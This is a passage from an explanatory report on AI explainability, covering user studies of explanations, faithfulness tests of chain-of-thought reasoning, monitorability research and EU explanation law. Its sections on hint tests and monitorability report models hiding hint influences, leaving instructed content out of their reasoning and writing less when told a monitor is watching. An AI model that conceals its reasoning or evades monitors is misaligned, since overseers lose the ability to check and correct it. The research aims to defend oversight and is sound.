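| After writing an explanation of the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
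| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The SHAP values made the online group feel that they understood the model better. Participants then took an eight-question test. In six questions, they predicted the model's risk estimate for a new loan request, choosing from five ranges. In the other two, they picked the riskiest or safest of three requests. Random guessing would average about 1.9 correct answers (6/5 + 2/3). The supervised group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66.

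Taking the test barely lowered participants' confidence in their understanding. Their ratings fell when they saw their scores and, in the supervised group, when they had to write an explanation. Writing an explanation hardly affected ratings in the online group, which had spent under four minutes exploring the SHAP values, compared with nearly ten for the supervised group. By the end, the online group rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any SHAP values.

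This is good evidence that people's first ratings were too high, but weaker evidence of whether the SHAP values helped. Chromik and colleagues did not give the test to anyone who had seen only the predictions, so the SHAP values might have raised scores a little or not at all. The drop in ratings is also unsurprising, because people had learned that they got five questions out of eight wrong. The original experiments on the illusion are more striking because ratings fell without anyone marking the answers.

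Recordings of six participants thinking aloud show how the misunderstandings arose. They noticed a striking case, made a rule from it and remembered the rule. For example, one decided that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk and missed that gender was also affecting the prediction. Each SHAP value correctly described one loan request, but a handful of them did not describe the model as a whole.

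### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, measured this kind of overreach directly. They showed 200 people, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning, four explanations of models that predict disease:

- a ranking of how much the model relies on each input overall;
- a map of how the prediction changes as two inputs vary;
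- a counterfactual explanation;
- the model itself, as an equation or a decision tree.

For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it settled and one that it left open. They could answer "true", "false" or "cannot infer", and for the open statement "cannot infer" was correct. For example, if the ranking put insulin near the top, participants still couldn't tell from it whether more insulin raised or lowered the predicted risk.

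| Explanation | Correct about what it states | Correct about what it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Map of two inputs | 85% | about 24% |
| Ranking of inputs | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual explanation | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures are estimates from the paper's regression results. In three of the four cases, people scored below the 33% expected from random guessing on the open statement. When shown the ranking or the model itself, people who got the open statement wrong were more confident than those who got it right.

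In the rental case, a reader would make the same kind of error by taking "one year of rental history would have changed the result" to mean that rental history affects the model's output more than income does. The letter doesn't make that comparison, and the conclusion is false for some comparison groups.

Some of the errors may come from the format, since people expect questions to have answers. Participants chose "cannot infer" for fewer than two of their eight statements, and they were not simply defaulting to it when unsure. But they could barely tell when it was the right answer. By a rough calculation from the same figures, they chose it about 28% of the time when it was right and 19% when it was wrong.

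Xuan and colleagues conclude that people misread an explanation more when it is easier to follow. The evidence for this is weaker, because it comes from four explanations, and only the counterfactual one stood out on the statements that the explanations left open. The model itself was the hardest to understand, yet people still read a great deal into it. Participants who understood more of what the explanations stated were also no worse at spotting what the explanations left open. It is safer to conclude that testing people on what an explanation states, as most evaluators do, will miss many of their mistakes.

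### Explanations in fluent language

*The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) studied systems that answer questions about pictures and give a reason in ordinary sentences, without coefficients or charts. In half of the cases, the researchers secretly gave the system a greyscale copy of a picture that participants saw in colour. They used only pictures where this turned a right answer into a wrong one. Half of the 160 participants saw only the answers, and the other half also saw the reasons.

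When the system had only greyscale pictures, people who read its reasons rated its ability to recognise colours at about 2.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 among people who saw only the answers. The reasons should have lowered that rating by helping people work out that the system couldn't see colour. People who read the reasons also rated its other abilities higher. This may be partly because the systems guessed colours from context, for instance by mentioning green trees in a picture they had received in grey. However, participants could see that the answers were wrong, and their ratings stayed low with or without the reasons.

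In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people estimate the chance that a language model's answers were correct. They scored these estimates by the probability that a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60.

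Longer explanations made people more confident in the models' answers but no better at telling which were right. Participants scored 0.54 at this with long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) and 0.57 when they saw only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The two scores are not reliably different. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all several generations old. Newer models are right more often, but a reader who judges answers by their length still couldn't tell which ones are wrong.

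Tone has a similar effect. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, gave 800 people one chain of reasoning each, in which a model judged whether something in a picture was morally acceptable. The researchers had planted errors in most of the chains. Readers reported an error in 69% of chains that contradicted themselves and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in about 16% of the sound chains, so some of the correct reports were probably guesses.

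Confident wording such as "without doubt" made readers less likely to report an error. If half of readers would report a given error when the wording is neutral, the effect implies that about 38% would report it when the wording is confident. Readers' trust in the system hardly changed, so a survey about trust would not have detected the difference.

On a seven-point scale, people trusted chains with contradictions or inventions about a point less than sound ones, and those who reported an error tended to trust the system less. Park and colleagues' interpretation that trust is disconnected from scrutiny therefore seems too strong. Readers did worse with missing steps, which they mostly overlooked and which lowered trust by only about a third of a point. The landlord's letter has this kind of flaw, because it contains nothing false but omits income.

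### A 2026 trial of visible reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies usually show users a summary of it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether this helps people who can't check an answer themselves. They gave 125 people with a high-school education eight hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they correctly judged to be right or wrong. They were in five groups, each of which saw different material.

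| Material shown | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |

Palod and colleagues found that showing people a model's full reasoning raised their acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 points and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. These people could tell right answers from wrong ones as well as those who read arguments for both sides. Even a one-sided argument widened the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers. These figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that visible reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not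 they are right, and that only two-sided arguments improve their judgement.

Only the two-sided version had results that were clearly in the better direction on both measures. But each group had just 25 people, so each percentage is based on about 100 judgements. Two groups could differ by as much as 14 points by chance, and the two-sided version reduced acceptance of wrong answers by seven points. The trial is a reason to test two-sided explanations on more people.

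A second result matters more for lay understanding. Participants also said whether the material had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the full reasoning, even though a different model had written the one-sided arguments afterwards, with no knowledge of how the first model had worked.

### When explanations helped

Most of the explanations that helped people judge an output looked different when the model was likely to be wrong. The formula for flats is the same for a sensible flat and an absurd one, so seeing it doesn't show people when the price is likely to be wrong. The red warning appeared only for the absurd flats, and people who saw it corrected the price by about a third of a standard deviation more.

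Expressions of doubt can work in the same way. Steyvers and colleagues had their models write answers that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", then, after the experiment, kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's confidence was a noticeably better guide to whether the answer was correct than it had been with ordinary explanations. Because the cases were selected afterwards, nobody used a system whose wording consistently matched its confidence. The matched wording also didn't help people answer the questions. Someone who doubts an answer still needs to know a better one, and when participants in these experiments overruled the model, they were right only 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time.

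Palod and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues that fits the same pattern. Explanations from a language model made people rely more on its answers, right or wrong, but showing sources, or inconsistencies within an explanation, made them rely less on the wrong ones. But sources don't always change behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links each claim in an answer about scientific papers to its evidence. The 26 participants trusted the language model less when they used the interface (an effect size of 0.44), but did not rely on the model's answers significantly less. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a moderate change.

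Other explanations helped people understand a model but didn't necessarily help them catch its errors. The map of two inputs did best in Xuan and colleagues' study, probably because people could read the answer off it. Xuan and colleagues cite an experiment by Cheng and colleagues on a university admissions system, in which people understood the algorithm better if they could interact with it or see its workings. Seeing the workings didn't make people feel they understood it better, the reverse of what happened with SHAP values. Xuan and colleagues also cite a study by Bove and colleagues, in which several counterfactual examples improved both people's understanding and their satisfaction.

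These mixed results are typical. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers that tested explanations on people. Explanations generally made people feel that they understood a model better, but had mixed effects on their demonstrated understanding, and about half of the studies of trust found no benefit. Interactive systems tended to do better, but when Chromik and colleagues let participants invent loan applicants and watch the predicted risk change, the participants still got fewer than three questions in eight right.

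## Explanations that are easy to follow but wrong about the model

The coefficients and SHAP values in those experiments came from the models themselves, so people who made mistakes had mostly misread accurate information. But people can also be misled by an explanation they understand correctly, if it misdescribes the model. They may have no way to notice, because a false explanation can be as short, clear and sensible as a true one.

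### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that researchers often confuse. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it accurately describes how the model produced its output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people, whether or not it is faithful. They give the example of a system with an extra component that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones. The component may get very good at giving reasons that people would give, but nothing guarantees that those reasons describe how the model produced its output.

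Suppose the landlord replaces the screening model but keeps the old letter. The new model ignores rental history and uses the applicant's current postcode:

z = −1.5 + 1.0r − 2.0d

Here r is still income divided by rent, and d is 1 for anyone living in a particular district and 0 for everyone else. The earlier applicant, who has no rental history and an income of 2.5 times the rent, lives in that district.

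| Application | z | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | −1.0 | 0.27 | Rejected |
| With one year of rental history | −1.0 | 0.27 | Rejected |
| With a postcode outside the district | 1.0 | 0.73 | Accepted |

The letter still gives the lack of rental history as the reason for the refusal. Most applicants would believe it, since landlords often ask about rental history and this applicant has none. But the applicant could spend a year renting a room in the same district, apply again and get the same refusal. The cheaper flat at 800 a month wouldn't help either, because the score would still be about −0.4. An applicant who would object to being judged by postcode also wouldn't know from the letter that this had happened.

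An honest explanation can match most of a model's decisions and still be wrong about how the model made them. Suppose 200 rental applicants all earn 2.5 times the rent. Half live in one district, and 90 of those have no rental history. Of the 100 who live elsewhere, only ten have none. The model rejects everyone in the district and accepts everyone else. Someone who studied the decisions without looking at postcodes might conclude that the model rejects people with no rental history. That rule would match 180 of the 200 decisions, or 90%, but the model decides by postcode and doesn't use rental history at all.

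### Why people's ratings measure plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people to rate explanations can't measure faithfulness, because people who knew how the model reached its output wouldn't need the explanation. They can only compare the explanation with what they would expect a sensible model to do. Applicants would probably rate the false letter as highly as a true one.

Even if an explanation helps users make better decisions, it may not be faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that supposedly highlights the words behind each of its answers. When the answer is right, it highlights random meaningful words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, so they would make better decisions with the highlights than without them. Yet every highlight misrepresents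 what the model used to reach its answer.

Whether this matters depends on what people use the explanation for. A user who only wants to know when to ignore the system may be happy with the commas. Jacovi and Goldberg contrast this with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here.

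Tests of faithfulness must not depend on anyone's opinion of the explanation. For feature attributions, researchers often use erasure. They remove the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and check whether the output changes, then remove the lowest-ranked inputs and check that it stays the same. The landlord's letter fails this kind of test because changing the rental history does not change the output. But erasure can miss an important input if another input can take its place, just as removing one route changes nothing in a network with two routes to the right name.

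Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same standard to models that are supposed to be readable by design. They treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that someone has to verify. The rental equation easily meets the standard, but they point out that researchers had called attention mechanisms, which weight the words in a text, inherently interpretable before later work cast doubt on that claim.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against judging explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. As Rudin also noted, an explanation that doesn't fully match a model is wrong about some inputs, so a determined critic can nearly always find a failure. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks or kinds of input. A method that works for film reviews might fail on question answering, but it could still be useful to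 someone who only analyses film reviews.

### Explanations that mainly persuade

If researchers and buyers judge methods by how convincing the results look, they will end up with methods that are good at convincing people. The danger is greatest when a company wants to show a customer, or an auditor without technical training, that its model is safe or fair. From outside, giving someone evidence that a model is fair can look the same as just persuading them. Researchers may also mislead people unintentionally if they try several ways of visualizing what a model responds to and keep the one that produces the most sensible pictures.

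Saliency maps, the classic example, highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. For a photograph of a bird, the map might highlight the bird. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested several methods by replacing a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrawing the maps. A map that shows what the network has learned should change drastically when the learned parameters are replaced. Some maps did, but those from a popular method called guided backpropagation hardly changed when the researchers randomised the network's upper layers. The method was behaving much like an edge detector, so the bird's outline, which people had taken as evidence about the network, came largely from the photograph.

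This check doesn't require human judgement or knowledge of the right explanation. It can only detect failures, though, because a map might change when the parameters change and still be wrong.

### Testing a language model's written reasoning

The reasoning that many language models write before they answer, known as a chain of thought, is far easier to read than a saliency map. Anyone familiar with the subject can follow it, and it looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. If it were reliable, auditors and non-experts could use the same text.

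The usual test of its faithfulness works by planting an influence that the researchers know about. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used this procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
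4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of switches in which the reasoning mentions the hint's influence. If a hint changes 40 answers and the reasoning mentions its influence in ten of them, the rate is 25%.

That was the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, as Young reports it. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China, mentioned the hint in 39% of the cases where it changed the answer. In most such cases, then, the reader saw an argument for the hinted option but no mention of the hint. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a detailed explanation was not more likely to be honest. In another part of the study, the rewards used in training made models rely on hints more, but the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

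The landlord's system would fail the same kind of test, because changing only the postcode would change the decision, but the letter would still give rental history as the reason.

### How much the result depends on the test

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Written hints changed the answer in 10,276 of 29,880 attempts, or about a third. The faithfulness rate averaged 69.7%, far higher than in Anthropic's study, and ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model uses for each token explained very little of the variation.

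DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in one study and 74.8% in the other. Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made them harder to leave out. The type of hint also mattered a great deal.

| What the hint told the model | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 53.9% |
| A tag attached to the question lists this option as correct | 69.9% |
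| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The models' explanations were more likely to reveal cheating than to reveal that a model had deferred to an expert or stuck to an earlier answer. This makes them fairly useful for detecting cheating, but less useful for checking whether a model gave an answer to please the user.

The rate also depends on how acknowledgements are identified. Young's main figures come from a language model that judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method, which accepted any matching phrase, such as "the professor believes", and used a panel of three models for the remaining cases, gave an average of 82.6%. For the professor hint, the first method gave 53.9% and the second gave 97.3%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh of the 12 models under the first method and top under the second.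 A company could therefore improve its model's published score considerably by choosing a different method.

Some of the switches may also have happened by chance. When a model gives several options similar probability on a hard question, any extra text could change its answer, sometimes to the hinted one. Reasoning that leaves out the hint would be accurate in those cases.

Young's simple keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the written reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they had recognised, but the answers may omit the hint simply because they are short and nobody asked for a list of influences. Either way, a lay reader who reads only the final answer will usually see no mention of the hint.

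### Is unmentioned reasoning false or just incomplete?

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez and colleagues, 2025) makes a more moderate argument than its sceptical title suggests, according to Zaman and Srivastava's *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025). Barez and colleagues accept that written reasoning helps with communication and with watching for unwanted behaviour. But because this reasoning may be unfaithful, they say people shouldn't rely on it alone, and they call for methods that check it against what happens inside the model.

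Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A network's computation is spread over many components, so any account of it in a few sentences has to leave things out. Reasoning that omits the hint might still describe the rest of the computation accurately. The landlord's original letter was incomplete in this way because it left out income but gave a reason that did affect the decision, whereas the letter from the postcode model gives a reason that had no effect.

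To look for this difference, they first reproduced the usual result on three small models, in which at least 80% of the reasoning failed the hint test. Then they replaced the failing reasoning with three dots and asked for the answer again. If the answer changed, the model had been using the text. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one.

They also generated 128 responses to each question to see whether the hint would turn up eventually. They used this formula for the chance that at least one of k responses mentions it:

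faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of responses that switched to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If one of ten responses mentions the hint, a random sample of five has a 50% chance of including it, since 1 − 126/252 = 0.5.

With the professor hint, one model reached nearly 90% at k = 16. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that the reasoning was often merely incomplete. But if every response were equally likely to mention the hint, a 13% chance per response would be enough to reach nearly 90% in 16 attempts. People normally see one response, which would leave out the hint about 87% of the time. For hints in tags or visual markings, extra attempts hardly helped the small models. Zaman and Srivastava argue that this difference between hints counts against the idea that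 the method just picks out lucky responses, but the result would also be flat if the models almost never mentioned those hints.

Their best evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. It can act directly, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. They measured each route by mixing and matching questions and reasoning. These numbers are invented:

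| Question | Reasoning | Probability of the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 10% |
| With the hint | Written without the hint | 30% |
| Without the hint | Written with the hint | 35% |

The direct effect is 20 percentage points (30 − 10), and the effect through the reasoning is 25 points (35 − 10). In the real experiments with the professor hint, the effect through the reasoning was reliably above zero for all three small models and all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. The reasoning text therefore contributed to the answer and wasn't just a justification added after the model had settled on one.

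This counters the claim that written reasoning has no effect on the model's answer, but it doesn't help a reader find the hint. The model's written argument leads to the professor's answer and influences the result, yet the reader can't tell that the professor had anything to do with it. For someone checking for a particular influence, such as postcode, incomplete reasoning can mislead as much as false reasoning.

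### Reasoning as evidence

An overseer can learn a lot from a model's written reasoning without treating it as a full explanation. If a model writes that it plans to fake a test result, that is a good reason to investigate, even if other things also influenced the model. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend monitoring reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour alongside other safety methods. They accept that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed, and warn that the opportunity to monitor reasoning may be fragile.

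*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two properties that are easier to check than faithfulness. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output. A proof with a missing step has poor coverage, and a reader can find the gap without knowing anything about the network. Good coverage doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because a model might write out a complete and valid argument after reaching the answer another way.

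Monitoring a model's written reasoning works best when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing things down. A model can follow a professor's hint without writing out its reasoning, so hint tests may make written reasoning look less useful for monitoring than it would be on a long, difficult task. But monitoring becomes less useful on hard tasks too as models get better at working things out without writing them down.

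### Models that need to write less

On December 2, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

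The institute measured the difficulty of the mathematics problems a model could solve without writing any working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models tested before it could only solve problems that would take about six minutes. Deciding on a tenancy application is much simpler than a 40-minute problem, so a model like this could probably do it without writing down any of the factors behind its decision.

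AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but struggled to keep it up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had found that leading models had little control over what they wrote, and presented this as reassuring. AISI's result applies to models explicitly told to hide something, and 凤凰网科技 notes that AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. In OpenAI's own tests, AI agents also wrote noticeably less reasoning once they were told that a monitor was watching.

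Part of the cause seems to be what makes models better in general. In November 2026, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI linked the ability to reason silently to lower perplexity, a measure of a model's uncertainty about the next token, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* Developers try to reduce perplexity because it usually makes a model more capable. Some changes to a network's design also improved silent reasoning, while reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models could increase control over what the reasoning contains.

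Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies, since a model that can reason silently may still write everything down, but they still expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models improve. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and calls on all the leading AI companies to publish their figures, as OpenAI has done.

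Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. This training worked on three models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, for instance by compressing it. On models with undamaged reasoning, it helped monitors predict unsafe responses and made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

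These are real benefits for anyone who needs a warning, but the training rewards predicting the output, which can succeed for the wrong reason. Among the 200 rental applicants, a lack of rental history predicted 90% of the decisions of a model that did not use it. To find out whether the training also improves faithfulness, researchers would need to plant factors and check whether the reasoning mentions them.

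### Translating activations into words

A model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced it, so an auditor could try to find the influence in the model's internal activity instead. This activity consists of long lists of numbers, called activations, which some methods turn into words that anyone can recognise.

One of the simplest is the logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A language model normally converts its activations into scores for possible next tokens only after the last layer. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer:

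scores = U × LayerNorm(z)

Here z is the activation, LayerNorm rescales it, and U contains a row of numbers for every token in the model's vocabulary. Suppose the rescaled activation is (1, −1) and the rows for "professor", "however" and "cat" are (2, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 1). Multiplying each row by the activation, number by number, and adding the results gives scores of 3, 1 and −2, so the lens would output "professor".

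Zaman and Srivastava used the lens on reasoning that never mentioned the professor in the hint. In some places, words such as "professor" or "Stanford" were among the five highest-scoring tokens at some layer. These places were often near the word "answer", at words such as "however" that mark a turn in the argument, and at the start of numbered steps. The hint seemed to be active inside the model while the model wrote about something else.

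A word from the lens can be as plausible and unfaithful as a letter from a landlord. The prompt contains "professor", so a trace of the word inside the network is unsurprising and may not affect the answer. Zaman and Srivastava recognise this, which is why they also ran the test that separates the hint's direct effect from its effect through the reasoning. That test shows that the written reasoning affects the answer, but not that the activations they read as "professor" do.

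More ambitious methods use a second language model to describe activations in whole sentences. Non-experts can follow sentences more easily than a list of tokens, but the second model can also more easily invent a plausible explanation. An auditor can check the description as they would one of a single neuron, by using it to predict when the activation will occur in new text. The description should also be more accurate than a guess from someone who has seen only the prompt, since otherwise it may contain no information from inside the network.

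The most direct check is to change the activation and see how the output changes. Karvonen and Marks (2025), cited by Zaman and Srivastava, reduced racial and gender bias in language models by intervening on their internal representations. An auditor could do the same with a language model that screens tenants. If, according to a description, a pattern of activity represents the applicant's district and the model counts it against them, removing the pattern should raise the scores of applicants from that district and leave other applicants' scores roughly unchanged.

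## What the law requires for inspectors and for affected people

European data protection law and American credit law both entitle people to accurate reasons for certain decisions, so a landlord who sends applicants a plausible but false explanation may be breaking the law. The EU's AI Act also requires companies to document their systems for officials, so it covers both auditability and lay understanding.

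### Documents for inspectors under the AI Act

The AI Act places its main duties on companies that make or use high-risk systems. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, a company that sells tenant-screening software is its provider, and a landlord who uses it to let flats professionally is a deployer.

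The provider of a high-risk system has to write technical documentation, and its main readers are the authorities that check whether the system complies. Annex IV lists the contents, which according to Hogan Lovells' *Technical documentation obligations for AI providers* include the system's "general logic", the main design choices and assumptions, the architecture and the training data.

The provider of the rental model could print its equation. The Act doesn't define how detailed the "general logic" must be for a large network. A provider might describe the inputs and the training objective without explaining how the trained network turns an application into a refusal, so an opaque model with complete documents could probably comply. A provider that tried to describe a circuit instead would face the disagreement Mahale measured between equally defensible analyses.

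The European Commission's *Annex 4* also requires the provider to assess which technical measures will help deployers, the people who use the system, interpret its outputs. This supports two other duties. Under Article 13, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output correctly and override it.

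In the rental case, the overseer might be a letting agent, who is neither an auditor nor the person the decision affects. The Act doesn't specify how much the agent must know about AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), providers and deployers originally had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since July 2026, they have only had to support its development and need not guarantee any specific level.

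The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made that change, also strengthened some inspectors' powers. The European Commission's AI Office can order companies to provide access to their AI systems and explain them, and can appoint independent auditors. It can fine a company that gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. But these powers cover only systems that the AI Office supervises itself, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those in very large online platforms. A small tenant-screening tool would normally fall to a national authority.

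National bodies that enforce equality law are also entitled to a system's documentation "in accessible language". An inspector who knows a great deal about discrimination may know very little about machine learning, so even documents for officials sometimes have to be readable by non-experts.

### The affected person's right under Article 86

Article 86, headed *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, gives a person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, covering the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers most kinds of high-risk system listed in Annex III. It applies when the deployer bases a decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right can still apply when a human made the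 final decision.

Annex IV and Article 86 therefore assign the two kinds of interpretability to different parties. The software company, which knows how the model works, writes documentation for the authorities, while the landlord has to explain the refusal to the applicant. A landlord who bought the software may know only what is in the company's instructions.

The Act doesn't define "clear" or "meaningful". *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* similarly describes explanations as a basis for exercising other rights. The Act's right to an explanation applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one. An article published by AlgoSoc, a research programme, argues that it may add little in practice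 to the older right in data protection law.

It is uncertain whether Article 86 would help the rental applicant. Annex III includes AI systems meant "to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score", which the law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes as a significant focus for banks. A landlord could argue that the model predicts whether a tenancy will succeed, which also depends on how tenants treat the flat. The applicant could reply that income and rental history mainly indicate whether someone will pay the rent, and that the Act's introductory recitals mention access to housing as a reason for treating credit scoring as high-risk. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May, and the final version is due by August 2027.

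### When these duties apply

The July 2026 amendment postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026) notes that the amendment did not change the substance of Annex III.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 86, under the Act's general start date | 2 August 2026 |
| Annex IV documentation and Articles 13 and 14, for systems listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
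| The same duties, for AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the date that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* gives for every provision without a date of its own. The amendment did not change this, because it postponed only parts of Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

An applicant would still struggle to use the right today. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new rules start, unless the design changes significantly later. Read literally, this exemption extends to Article 86, so a landlord who installs a screening model in November 2027 and never redesigns it might never owe anyone an explanation under the AI Act. Even so, systems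 intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies and is likely to be more useful to the applicant. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The leading ruling on what that phrase means is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22.

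An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. CK asked how the assessment worked, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told CK. It lost in 2019 but still provided nothing more.

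The explanation CK did receive was unhelpful and possibly false. It described certain socio-demographic data as equally weighted and came with a score indicating very good credit standing. Yet the refusal was based on an assessment that CK could not afford €10 a month.

When CK tried to enforce the 2019 decision, a court in Vienna asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's list included CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, CK's value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, the company would also have to list scores it had produced by the same method in the six months before and after CK's. This would have made the system largely auditable by CK. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

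The Court of Justice began with the word "meaningful", whose counterparts in other languages differ in emphasis. The Dutch and Portuguese words emphasise that the information is useful, the Romanian word that it is relevant, and the Spanish and Polish words that it is important. The English and German words can also mean that it is understandable. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to be intelligible as well as useful, relevant and important.

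The Court then ruled that the company has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company has to give an explanation even if its system is complicated. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the score it gave CK differed from the assessment behind the refusal.

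Trade secrets don't automatically override the right. A company that believes an explanation would reveal one must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The ruling therefore rejected an Austrian law that, as a rule, excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

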